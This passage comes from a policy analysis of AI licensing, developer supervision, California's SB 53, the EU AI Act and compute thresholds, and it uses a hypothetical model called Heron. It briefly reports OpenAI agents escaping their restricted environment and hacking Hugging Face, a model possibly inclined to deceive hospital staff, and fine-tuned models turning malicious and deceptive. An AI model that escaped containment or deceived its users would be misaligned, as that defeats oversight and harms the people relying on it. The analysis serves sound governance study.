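Law professors Gianclaudio Malgieri and Frank Pasquale also want licences, but for high-risk AI. In their 2024 article *Licensing High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, they argue that the law has relied too much on remedies after harm has occurred, which often come too late or not at all. They would make high-risk AI unlawful by default. A developer could put a system into use only after showing a licensing agency that it was secure, accurate, non-discriminatory, appropriate to its purpose and open to correction.

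This is full licensing, but each use needs its own permission. Nobody can judge whether Heron is "appropriate" without knowing its use, such as summarising records for a doctor or helping a court decide who gets bail. The firm that built Heron into a record-summarising product for the hospital would have to argue that the product is appropriate, and permission for it would not show that the court's product is.

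The proposal is therefore close to deployment review and differs mainly in what happens when nobody decides. Under the White House memorandum M-25-21, a federal hospital assesses its own system and one of its officials accepts the risk. Under Malgieri and Pasquale's scheme, the system stays off until an outside agency is satisfied, and the applicant has the burden of proof. The scheme still has a serious weakness, given the exclusions in the federal inventory, because someone has to decide which uses are high-risk and the temptation to relabel them would remain.

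The two kinds of licence also deal with different harms. Malgieri and Pasquale are mainly concerned with people whom an organisation treats unfairly or inaccurately, and that organisation can be required to apply for a licence. Their scheme does little to stop an anonymous user who wants to attack a power grid. Requiring a licence to release Heron might stop that user, but it wouldn't protect a patient from a bad summary.

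### Amodei's plan of November 2026

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, recalls that in 2023 and 2024 his company thought it was too early for binding rules because nobody knew what form the risks would take or how to test for them. It backed transparency laws such as California's SB 53 instead. Amodei now thinks the danger is clear. His main example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview model. He writes that its skill in cyber operations created the potential to disrupt banks and critical infrastructure.

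The June essay called for compulsory outside testing of models above a computing threshold, under a system modelled on agencies like the FAA. The tests would cover cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that could bring on the other three dangers sooner. The government could block a release that posed an unacceptable risk in any of these areas, with protections against political favouritism.

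On 30 November Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), an outline for legislation. Companies would have to assess the risks whenever they started training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would have to disclose serious incidents. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would work within each company with roughly an employee's access. The government could block training and internal use as well as release. Anderljung and colleagues made a similar move in 2023, from a licence for release to one for development.

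Amodei's plan would create a power to block releases, which is not quite a licence. Under a licence, a company cannot release a model until the authority approves it. Under a power to block, it can go ahead unless the authority objects, so a shortage of staff would let models through rather than delay them. American drug regulators once had a similar problem because the 1938 act gave them only 60 days to refuse an unsafe medicine, which Congress extended to 180 in 1962. How strict Amodei's plan would be depends on whether companies would have to wait for the test results, and for how long.

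The most unusual part is a "speed limit". Amodei suggests that a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days, a period an agency could lengthen, before using a much more capable frontier model to improve future ones. AI companies already use their models to help build the next ones. If a model could design a better successor without human help, and that successor could do the same, abilities might grow faster than anyone could check them. A waiting period would at least give internal use a definite start date, which it often lacks.

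The delay might not achieve much. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project, a research group, and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by about four months. A company could continue its research with the best model it had already cleared, which would be only slightly worse than the new one.

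Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project similarly estimates in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Both estimates come from the same group's forecasting work, so their rough agreement is weak confirmation, and Lifland stresses how uncertain his figures are. He still supports the wait but would make it longer.

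Lifland also supports the power to block, but he doubts that a well-defined procedure can prevent arbitrary decisions, as Amodei hopes. He thinks the science of risk assessment is too weak for that, so officials will have to make judgement calls that companies dispute. In his view this is still better than trusting a company to weigh the public's risk against its own benefit.

Amodei agrees that voluntary action isn't enough, since a single company that doesn't go along can endanger the public. Anthropic has still adopted its own 14-day wait. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that the company also put off training its next model from November to January to improve security and alignment (making a model's behaviour match what its developers intend).

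### Whether the plan amounts to regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council on science and technology, called the plan obvious "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that ends up serving the companies it is supposed to restrain. In *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, VandeHei and Allen (2026) quote his argument that a large laboratory with one family of models can absorb the fixed costs of testing and audits, but businesses building many small custom models cannot.

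This would be a strong objection to licensing every model. It is weaker against licensing only frontier models, because a firm that adapts a small model to sort invoices would never come near the threshold. The burden would fall hardest on companies trying to catch up with the leaders, which would have to pay for tests before they had the leaders' revenue. Subsidies would help them, as Anderljung and colleagues suggested, and so would exemptions by size, like the revenue threshold in California's law. But a small company's model can be as dangerous as a large one's, so exempting small companies from paperwork is easier to defend than exempting them from testing.

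VandeHei and Allen reply to Sacks that safety advocates have long worried about smaller models too, especially ones that people can download and strip of their safeguards. But this reply also supports his case, because if small models are dangerous enough to need licences, the rules must cover many more developers, and the burdens he complains of become real. Supporters of licensing have to choose between a narrow rule that misses some dangerous models and a broad one that favours large companies.

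People who want more regulation have also criticized Amodei's motives. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes serious harm more likely, but points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. He asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. A slowdown could suit the company in front, but a government able to block frontier training would have the most power over the companies with the strongest models, including Anthropic.

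Capture can also happen after a law passes, if the regulator depends on the companies for its knowledge. Anderljung and colleagues themselves warned about this, and recommended hiring independent experts and making officials wait before taking jobs with companies they had regulated. Outside evaluators with employee-like access would need similar rules, because they would learn a great deal that the public can't see and could come to share the outlook of the employees they worked beside.

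### The bills in Congress

Congress had several proposals before it in autumn 2026. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that in mid-September Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let the federal government block unsafe models, impose a duty of care on AI companies, and override state AI laws. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) adds that the commerce secretary might gain the power to ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm.

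A duty of care alone is weaker than a licence, because Larkfield could release Heron first and produce its proof when the secretary asked. Adding the power to block releases would make the bill much stronger, but state laws would be lost in exchange. Amodei opposes that trade. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that any federal law should mainly set a minimum that states can add to, and that obeying it shouldn't protect a company from being sued for carelessness.

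Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, have pursued compulsory review for longer. *Certified Safe* lists their 2023 framework as an endorsement of approval regulation. In September 2025 they introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would bar developers from releasing the most advanced models unless they take part in a Department of Energy testing programme. A year later they were pressing congressional leaders to hold a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reports in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*.

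None of this had become law by 2 December, when VandeHei and Allen wrote that the eleven weeks since Amodei's first call for a slowdown had brought "no new laws, no real enforcement". Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bills that Congress has not passed when its term ends in January 2027. The Democrats, who will then control both houses, have promised to make AI a priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto whatever they pass. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate.

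### What a licence would leave to deployment review

Most supporters of licensing do not claim that it could replace the review of particular uses. Anderljung and colleagues accept much of Narayanan and Kapoor's point that harm depends on context, which nobody can see while the model is in training. A licensing authority knows no more about that context than Larkfield does.

They also leave out narrow models, even very dangerous ones. Researchers once set a drug-discovery system to look for poisons, and it identified more than 40,000 candidates, including known chemical weapons. Anderljung and colleagues would handle such systems with rules aimed at that specific danger, because they think the harm is easier to foresee when a model does only one thing. They would also like companies that make custom DNA to screen for dangerous sequences. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this kind of defence,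 which operates outside the model.

Amodei would limit the power to block releases to a short list of grave risks. A model could pass the tests for all of them and still be bad at summarising medical records, so the hospital would have to run its own trial whether or not Heron had a licence. He is less enthusiastic about regulating "downstream applications", such as new medicines that AI helps to discover, because he worries more that slow agencies will hold back progress than that they will miss important risks.

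Supporters of licensing also concede that some facts emerge only in use. Anderljung and colleagues quote Amodei's earlier remark that you have to give a model to a million people before you discover some of what it can do. They regard gradual release as one of the main ways developers have learned about their models' abilities and weaknesses. An authority that held Heron back until it had complete evidence would therefore never approve its release. It has to permit some use on incomplete evidence, and then depend on hospitals, police forces and other users to report what they find.

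## The case for supervising the developer, or for combining both kinds of rule

Licensing Heron requires examining a specific model, and reviewing the hospital's summaries requires examining a specific use. In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), the policy analyst Dean Ball and the Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that models and uses change too quickly to be good targets for regulation, and that the law should regulate the company instead. The European Union regulates both models and uses, with separate rules for each in one law.

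### Why models and uses make poor targets

Laws usually identify powerful models by setting a threshold for the computing power used to train them. In autumn 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that works through a question before answering and does better the longer it runs. Part of its ability therefore comes from computing power used after training, which the threshold doesn't count. A much smaller version, o1-mini, beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding. Its training almost certainly fell below the threshold of 10^26 operations in SB 1047, a California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September.

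It is also unclear what to count. Larkfield might use one model to write training data for another, restart a failed run from a saved copy, or have Heron design a successor that needs far less computing. Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could settle such questions, but different states might settle them differently, and companies would try to stay just under the threshold. A law could instead name dangerous abilities directly, but if a company came under the law only by finding such an ability, it would have a reason not to look for one.

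Some dangers don't come from any single model. A foreign spy might steal the algorithm behind Heron, or an engineer Larkfield never vetted might sabotage its safety software. Larkfield might also own one model that acts skilfully by itself but knows little about pathogens, and a weaker one that knows a lot about them. Testing each alone would not show what they could do together.

A different problem with rules on use is that users can't see some of the dangers. If training has left Heron inclined to deceive people, the hospital is unlikely to find out, and Heron may deceive the hospital's own staff. Ball and Ramakrishnan also think that rules on use cost more than they appear to, because so many organisations have to follow them.

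Their example is HB 1709, a Texas bill that legislators considered until March 2025. It would have required impact assessments and risk plans for AI that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans or health care. A small business that advertised a job on social media might have needed both, because an algorithm decides who sees the advertisement. This objection is partly to one badly drafted definition. But the White House memorandum's narrower "principal basis" test let federal agencies exclude many of their own systems, and a definition broad enough to prevent that may also cover the job advertisement.

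Ball and Ramakrishnan agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that safety is often not a property of a model. Narayanan and Kapoor look to email scanners and hospital procedures for safety, but Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that the developer builds and runs many of the most widely used systems itself.

### Which companies, and what they would owe

Under their sample wording, the law would cover any company that spent more than $1 billion developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They estimate that five to ten American firms are at the frontier. Legislators without technical training can follow a company's spending more easily than changes in how engineers train models. A company might try to split its spending among subsidiaries, but courts and bank regulators already have ways to treat related firms as one.

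The comparison with banks is central to their argument. A medicine that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of something its maker does later, so regulators can approve the product. A bank's failings can quickly make a safe financial product risky, so regulators supervise the bank. Larkfield resembles a bank as long as it runs Heron on its own computers, where it can change the model or let its security lapse. The comparison is weaker for open weights, because nothing Larkfield does after publishing them will make the copies safer.

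Ball and Ramakrishnan don't specify what duties companies should have, partly because the two may disagree about them. The lightest version would only require companies to disclose their tests, their risky internal uses and any dangerous abilities they find. The heaviest would resemble the regulation of nuclear power stations, with operating licences and continuous inspection. In between, a company might need a chief risk officer who reports to the board, or independent auditors for its riskiest decisions.

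Disclosure shows the practical advantage of their approach. If Larkfield must report whenever it releases a "new model", someone has to decide whether a retrained Heron is new. Ball and Ramakrishnan would have Larkfield report regularly on everything it is training, storing or running, and whenever it makes a decision likely to add major abilities or serious risk. Larkfield would then have to report the retrained Heron whether it called it Heron 2 or an update.

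An obvious weakness of the spending threshold is that companies spending well below $1 billion will be able to build models that help terrorists make weapons if training becomes cheap enough. Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and say they "do not have any very good answer" to the risks from models behind the frontier. They recommend spending heavily on protecting critical infrastructure, and think supervising the leading companies would still be necessary.

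### Ball's plan for private auditors

Ball wrote about the subject again in June 2026, after the US government had restricted the release of two new models. In *What Should Be Done*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, he complained that nobody, including the government, knew what a company had to do to get permission. He proposed starting from the safety frameworks that leading companies already publish, which describe the dangers they test for and the precautions they take.

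A company may not follow the framework it publishes, so Ball would have private auditors check. They would also examine how companies control the use of AI to build better AI. The government would certify the auditors, perhaps with separate bodies for cyber risks, biological risks and internal governance. He prefers private auditors because they could pay technical experts more than the civil service can, buy computing power quickly and perhaps win the trust of foreign governments.

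The law could require the largest companies to be certified by these auditors. It could instead give certified companies some protection from lawsuits, or the government could refuse to buy from uncertified ones. Ball expects insurers and large customers to avoid uncertified companies anyway.

Ball accepts that auditors would at first be checking companies against rules the companies wrote. He replies that the companies currently know most about what good rules would look like, and that auditors working inside several of them would learn enough to help write common standards. This is plausible, but the standards would come after some of the models they are meant to govern. Ball also disclosed interests in the outcome. He was about to join OpenAI and had ties to Fathom, an organisation that promotes this kind of auditing.

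The auditing profession he describes barely exists. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) finds that even the best outside assessments of AI lack features that are standard in older industries, such as extensive use of confidential information. It proposes four levels of assurance, from a time-limited audit of one system to continuous checks designed to work even if someone tries to deceive the auditor. It also recommends that audits cover the whole organisation, including internal use of its models.

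### California's first year

California's SB 53 comes closest to putting this idea into law. Its full set of duties depends on both the computing power used to train a company's model and the company's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan had suggested that a law could use a model to decide which companies to cover, then regulate each company's conduct as a whole. They called this a sensible intermediate step, though it keeps the problems of counting computing power.

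If Larkfield is covered, it must publish its framework and follow it. When it releases Heron, it must also publish a report on the model and its risk assessments. The state can seek up to $1 million for each violation, a small sum for a company of that size, but it can't order Larkfield to delay the release. The failed SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down completely. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* reports that legislators dropped this requirement after critics called it technically infeasible and a barrier to open-source development.

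*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others on implementing SB 53, defends the law's general approach. It argues that governments don't know enough to write detailed rules, and that serious harm may come first if they wait until they do. SB 53 lets companies design their own precautions and requires them to disclose evidence that later laws can draw on. New York and Illinois have since passed similar laws.

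The "verify" half is much weaker. In *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), the campaign group ARI objected that the state had no systematic way to check compliance and would depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. The law is also meant to gather evidence about AI risks, but it didn't require a report on one of the clearest examples so far. OpenAI's AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke out of their restricted environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state said the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Singer and colleagues say California needs to make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents.

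Newsom ordered state agencies to draw up new safety plans in September 2026, reviving parts of the bill he had vetoed, according to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). Under the resulting recommendations, published on 18 November, the state would set minimum standards itself, require independent testing during training as well as before release, and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). It could also limit the use of AI that designs its own successors. These are proposals, but Newsom has already signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI, and AB 1405, which creates a register of AI auditors and standards for their independence.

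### The White House accord

The federal government has a voluntary form of developer supervision. On 29 September 2026, six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes a one-page document that calls for four layers of checks on the companies, including outside assessment and supervision by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding". It mentions possible future laws but does not create any.

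The accord had no deadlines until December. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the companies' promises since then. By 31 December, each will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" have an independent board committee meet to review compliance.

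The accord sets no deadline for the auditors to finish. They will also be in place a month before the standards they might check, and since each company's standards are internal, passing an audit may mean different things at different companies. Hiring an auditor by New Year's Eve is easy, but it matters more how much confidential information the auditor sees and who reads the findings. Companies that didn't sign, such as Microsoft and Amazon, have promised nothing under the accord.

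### What supervision can do about one release

Suppose Larkfield's framework forbids releasing any model that gives novices "substantial" help in growing a pathogen. Heron's test results are ambiguous. The managers decide that the help is real but not substantial, and set a release date.

An auditor can establish that Larkfield ran the tests it promised, that the right people saw the results and that the public report matches the private one. If managers hid a bad result, the auditor may well find it. But the framework lets Larkfield decide what "substantial" means, so an auditor who disagrees with its decision can only report the disagreement. California could go to court under SB 53 if Larkfield broke its framework or lied about the risks, whereas under the accord an unfavourable audit goes to the board committee for discussion.

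A compulsory certificate would give the auditor more power, because Larkfield couldn't operate without one. It would amount to a licence for the company, like a bank's. But withdrawing it over one disputed model would halt all of Larkfield's business, so an auditor would hesitate to do it, and the managers would know that. The regulator would also need a smaller power, such as an order to delay Heron for a month. Such an order would be a decision about one model, and someone would have to decide what evidence justifies it.

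Supervising the company therefore informs a release decision without replacing it. Supervision is more useful for finding things that a release review would miss, such as weak security or months of engineers using Heron to write the company's code. It also helps officials who later judge a release decide whether to believe what Larkfield tells them. California's advisers seem to have reached a similar view, since they want to add a shutdown power to the existing duties on companies.

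### Two layers in the EU's AI Act

The European Commission's original 2021 proposal sorted AI by how risky its use was. ChatGPT appeared while legislators were still debating it. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act* (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024) explains that a system like ChatGPT doesn't fit easily into any risk category because it has no single purpose. Legislators added separate rules for general-purpose models and agreed on the final text after a 36-hour negotiation in December 2023.

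The first layer applies to the model's *provider*, here Larkfield. It must document Heron, publish a summary of the training data and explain the model's abilities and limits to firms that build products with it. If training Heron took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold, the Act presumes that the model could cause harm on a very large scale. Larkfield must then test Heron for such risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. Larkfield doesn't need permission to release Heron. The European Commission's AI Office supervises these providers and enforces the rules, and the Commission can order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. California has no such power over a single release, though a recall can't retrieve open weights.

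The second layer covers systems for uses that the Act lists as high-risk. These include certain tools for policing, courts, hiring and education, and AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The firm that turns Heron into a product for judges becomes that system's provider. It must manage the risks, keep records and design the product so that people can oversee it. The court, as the *deployer*, must follow the instructions, assign competent staff to oversee the system and report serious problems. For most uses outside regulated products, the firm assesses its own compliance, so this isn't licensing either.

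Information is the main link between the layers. Larkfield tells the software firm what Heron can do, the firm tells the court how to use the product safely, and reports of problems are supposed to go back the same way. A third set of rules bans some practices, with narrow exceptions such as one for live face recognition by police.

In July 2026 the EU postponed much of the second layer through an amending law called the Digital Omnibus on AI. White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, sets out the new dates, which leave the Act only partly in force:

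| Date | Rules that start to apply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | First eight banned practices | In force |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties on providers of general-purpose models | In force |
| 2 August 2026 | Most transparency rules; AI Office's powers to enforce the duties on model providers | In force |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI that makes sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without consent; marking of AI-generated content by older systems | Just in force |
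| 2 December 2027 | Duties for listed high-risk uses, including policing and justice | Postponed from August 2026 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk AI in regulated products, including medical devices | Postponed from August 2027 |

The delay was partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A company that follows the official standards is presumed to comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had by then published one standard, on quality management. The Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models. It points companies to a voluntary code of practice, but following it doesn't create the same presumption.

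The delay gives some support to Ball and Ramakrishnan's complaint that rules on use are hard to write for so many activities. It also means that, for a year, Larkfield has duties under the Act for Heron while the firm selling a Heron product to judges has none of the high-risk duties. The hospital is more regulated than that firm, because medical-device and data-protection law still apply to it.

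### Where responsibility can fall between the layers

Even after every date has passed, the missed allergy may fall outside everyone's duties. Larkfield has to look for very large-scale harms, which don't include a bad summary on one ward. The software firm has high-risk duties only if its product falls within the lists. Under the Omnibus, AI that merely assists users doesn't automatically count as a safety component, provided its failure creates no risk to health or safety. A missed allergy plainly creates such a risk, but the firm may reply that its product is an office tool and that doctors are supposed to check the record. American agencies used much the same argument to take systems out of review.

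General-purpose assistants make this worse. Suppose a court starts using Larkfield's public chatbot to help interpret the law. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, explains that an organisation that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties. The court would then have to document a system it didn't build and can't inspect. Normally the original provider must help, but under the Act it doesn't have to hand over documents if it clearly ruled out high-risk uses. A sentence in Larkfield's terms of service could therefore leave the court with the whole burden, and the judges may not realise they have taken it on.

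A third gap is that the Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. If Larkfield used Heron only internally, to help build its next model, much of the European system would not apply, but California would at least require Larkfield to summarize the risks from that use.

Supervision is also split between the AI Office, which oversees Larkfield, and national authorities, which oversee most of the firms and organisations that use Heron. The Omnibus extends the AI Office's reach to certain systems built by the model's own provider, so one body can trace a fault in Larkfield's chatbot back to the model. If an independent firm built the product, a national authority has to notice the fault and persuade the AI Office that it lies in Heron. National authorities gained their enforcement powers in August 2026, but Data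 Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) points out that a country can't start enforcement in practice until it has set up its authority.

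## Why a general-purpose model is hard to license

European law lets Larkfield release Heron without permission. To require permission, a government would have to specify which models need it, what tests they must pass, and when a changed model needs permission again. American drug regulators have worked on such questions for more than a century. They are still unsettled for general-purpose models, and a hospital that reviews its own use of Heron faces some of the same difficulties.

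### Which models need a licence

Thresholds like California's and the EU's are based on the number of computing operations used to train a model, which engineers can estimate beforehand. A common rule of thumb is to multiply the number of weights by the number of *tokens* (words or pieces of words) in the training data, then by six. If Heron has 500 billion weights and Larkfield trains it on 15 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × (5 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13), or 4.5 × 10^25 operations. That is above the EU's threshold of 10^25 and below California's of 10^26.

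*Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, by the research group Epoch AI and policy writers from Google DeepMind, describes the advantages of compute as a measure. Auditors can check it afterwards, and it is comparable between companies. It was also a fair guide to a model's ability when legislators drafted the AI Act, because pre-training then took up 90 to 99% of the computation and more pre-training compute reliably produced a better model.

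That link is weakening, partly because the computation needed to reach a given ability keeps falling. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that it falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. An ability that takes 10^26 operations today would take 10^25 in about two years at the slow end of that range, or seven months at the fast end. A model could then have the abilities that worried California's legislators with only a tenth of the computation that brings a model under their law.

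Reasoning models such as o1 weaken it further. Epoch AI thinks that o1 probably started from an older model, GPT-4o, and that the extra training took less than a tenth of the computation of GPT-4o's pre-training. At its highest setting, o1 scored 77% on a set of very hard science questions, against 48% for GPT-4o. Some of that gain came from computation at the time of use. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) uses hypothetical figures, not measurements, to illustrate how far this could go. An ability that needs 10^26 training operations in a model that answers at once might need only 10^24 in one that attempts each question many times. The second model would fall well below even the EU's threshold.

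A developer can also copy a stronger model's abilities through *distillation*, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of its "teacher". An early student, DistilBERT, kept 97% of its teacher's ability with 3% of the training computation. Rules usually count only the computation used to train the student. Maldonado reports in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* that New York's law on frontier models originally covered distilled models, but that legislators removed that clause in March 2026 in favour of California's wording.

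While some capable models fall below the threshold, a growing number of ordinary ones will cross it. Grok 3 was the first model to pass 10^26 operations, in February 2025. Maldonado cites a projection of about 30 notable models above that level by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed the EU's lower threshold by the end of 2028. Raising the threshold would exempt more of the harmless models but miss more of the capable ones that are cheap to train.

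Defenders of thresholds reply that the compute count doesn't have to be decisive. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, published by LawAI, calls thresholds "one of the best options available" for identifying models that may need further scrutiny. In the EU, a company whose model exceeds the threshold can try to show that it is weaker than the most advanced models, and the Commission can change the threshold without a new law. The Commission has been slow to do so. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, but the Commission had not committed to one.

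Maldonado wants the law to define frontier models by what they can do, and to update the definition regularly. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, also wants definitions to focus on ability, though he finds training computation a workable stand-in. But under a definition based on ability, somebody would have to test a model to find out whether the law requires testing it. Counting training operations takes little effort and can be done before any testing, so it still makes sense for choosing which models to test. A low count doesn't justify ignoring a small model that a developer has distilled from a dangerous one.

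### Testing without a list of uses

A drug company applies to sell a medicine for a stated use in a defined group of patients, such as lowering blood pressure in adults. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) explain in *An FDA for AI?* that this greatly helps the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Many medicines can damage the liver, for example, and researchers have studied this damage for decades, so the agency knows what to measure. Trials can enrol enough patients to show how often the damage occurs. Because every patient takes the same molecule, the agency can combine the results.

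Heron has no stated use. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues at Stanford point out in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem* that computer scientists call such models "taskless", and ask how a regulator could set a standard for one. They contrast this with car crash tests, which imitate common accidents. Even crash tests can mislead, and their use of dummies modelled on men's bodies may help explain why women are less safe in real crashes.

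The original proposal for the EU's AI Act had this problem well before ChatGPT appeared. It relied on a system's "intended purpose", but *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act* (Boine and Rolnick, 2023) points out that GPT-3, one of the best language models of its day, had none. OpenAI had released GPT-3 ten months before the Commission published the proposal.

Carpenter and Ezell add that nobody can list everything that might go wrong. People can describe some harms but can't say how likely they are, and there are other harms nobody has thought of yet. Experts who attack a model to find its faults will mostly try the attacks they can imagine. American financial regulators had the same limitation before 2008, when their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

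Still, Carpenter and Ezell caution against reading their argument as proof that approval regulation is impossible. Some features of the AI industry suit it well. Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that the companies renting it out can notice a large run, and the cost may keep the number of developers small. Drug companies have a reason to behave well with the FDA, because most of their profit depends on new products that the agency has yet to approve. An AI company that releases a new model every few months would have the same reason to behave well with its regulator.

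Drug approval also developed slowly. In 1906 Congress gave the federal government power to inspect medicines and remove them from the market, but not to block them before sale. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and companies did not have to prove that their drugs worked until 1962. Better statistics and clinical trials made the stricter rules possible. Carpenter and Ezell think regulators could learn about AI in a similar way, starting with registration and incident reports. They admit that this is a poor plan for a disaster nobody can recover from.

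Approval fits better when the authority asks about one specific danger. There is no test for whether Heron is safe, but asking whether it helps novices grow a pathogen specifies a task and a group of people, as a drug trial does. The authority can't wait to count real attacks, so it would have to rely on a substitute, such as how far volunteers get with a harmless organism. The FDA does something similar when it approves cancer drugs because they shrink tumours, before anyone knows whether patients live longer. Doctors and researchers still argue about whether tumour shrinkage is good enough evidence.

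### When the approved model changes

A drug stays the same after approval, but developers update their models to fix faults and keep up with a changing world. Guha and colleagues ask when an update is large enough that the developer must apply again. If every update counts, the authority will get more applications than it can review, but if few do, the model in use will soon differ from the one it licensed.

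The FDA has begun to deal with this for medical devices that contain AI. A maker can describe planned updates in its original application, and one approval then covers them. The plan can't extend the device to a new hospital setting or a new group of patients. That limit is easy to state for a device that reads chest scans, but Heron can enter a new setting simply by gaining another customer.

Larkfield's customers change Heron too. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) calls anyone who modifies another company's model a "downstream developer". One common method is *fine-tuning*, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), it typically takes less than 1% of the computation of pre-training, so a small firm can afford it. Other firms connect the model to tools without changing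 its weights. Anthropic made its Claude model much better at programming by giving it access to software and databases.

These changes can make a model more dangerous by adding skills or removing safeguards, whether or not the firm intends it. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) cites an experiment in which researchers trained models to write insecure code. The models sometimes became malicious and deceptive on subjects unrelated to code. A firm that fine-tunes Heron to summarise medical records therefore can't assume that Larkfield's earlier test results still hold, even on subjects the fine-tuning didn't cover.

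Williams and colleagues compare three responses:

| Response | What it might require | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regulate the downstream developer | Test the modified model for new dangerous abilities; report incidents | There are a great many of them, and most know little about the original model |
| Regulate the original developer | Build in safeguards; restrict risky modifications | It can't foresee every change, and may forbid useful ones to be safe |
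| Add no new rules | Publish voluntary guidance; clarify who is liable for harm | May be too weak |

They recommend guidance now, and some duties on original developers whenever a government regulates them. Governments should then watch downstream developers and regulate the few who can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This is a sensible division of work as long as Larkfield runs Heron on its own computers, where it can refuse a customer's fine-tuning job. If Larkfield released the weights openly, it could no longer refuse these jobs, so it would have to meet its duties before publication, and the tests would have to include a serious attempt to remove Heron's safeguards.

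### Staff, delay and the advantage to large companies

A licensing authority has to write its criteria, judge applications, look for unlicensed models and withdraw licences. Guha and colleagues doubt that the US government could hire and keep enough technical staff to do this. They also warn that a single new agency might duplicate the work of agencies that already know their fields.

Carpenter and Ezell report that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. The EU has far fewer people for frontier AI. The Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff a few days before the Commission's enforcement powers took effect in August 2026 (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Those powers include fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). By October the Commission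 faced criticism over the pace and resourcing of enforcement (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*).

Approval also takes time. According to Guha and colleagues, the FDA's median review time was 2.8 years between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 it had fallen to about 10 months for standard applications, though some researchers think the agency saved time by accepting weaker evidence. If Larkfield released five versions of Heron a year, it would release four more during a ten-month review of one.

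The authority's own rules could take as long to issue. Under the usual procedure for an important federal regulation, as Mark and Scher describe it, the White House can take up to 90 days to review the proposal and another 90 to review the final text. Between the two reviews, the public normally gets 30 to 60 days to comment, or up to 180 if the rule is complex. These steps take 210 to 360 days if both reviews run the full 90 days, not counting the months spent writing the rule and answering comments. Congress could shorten this by exempting the authority from some of the steps.

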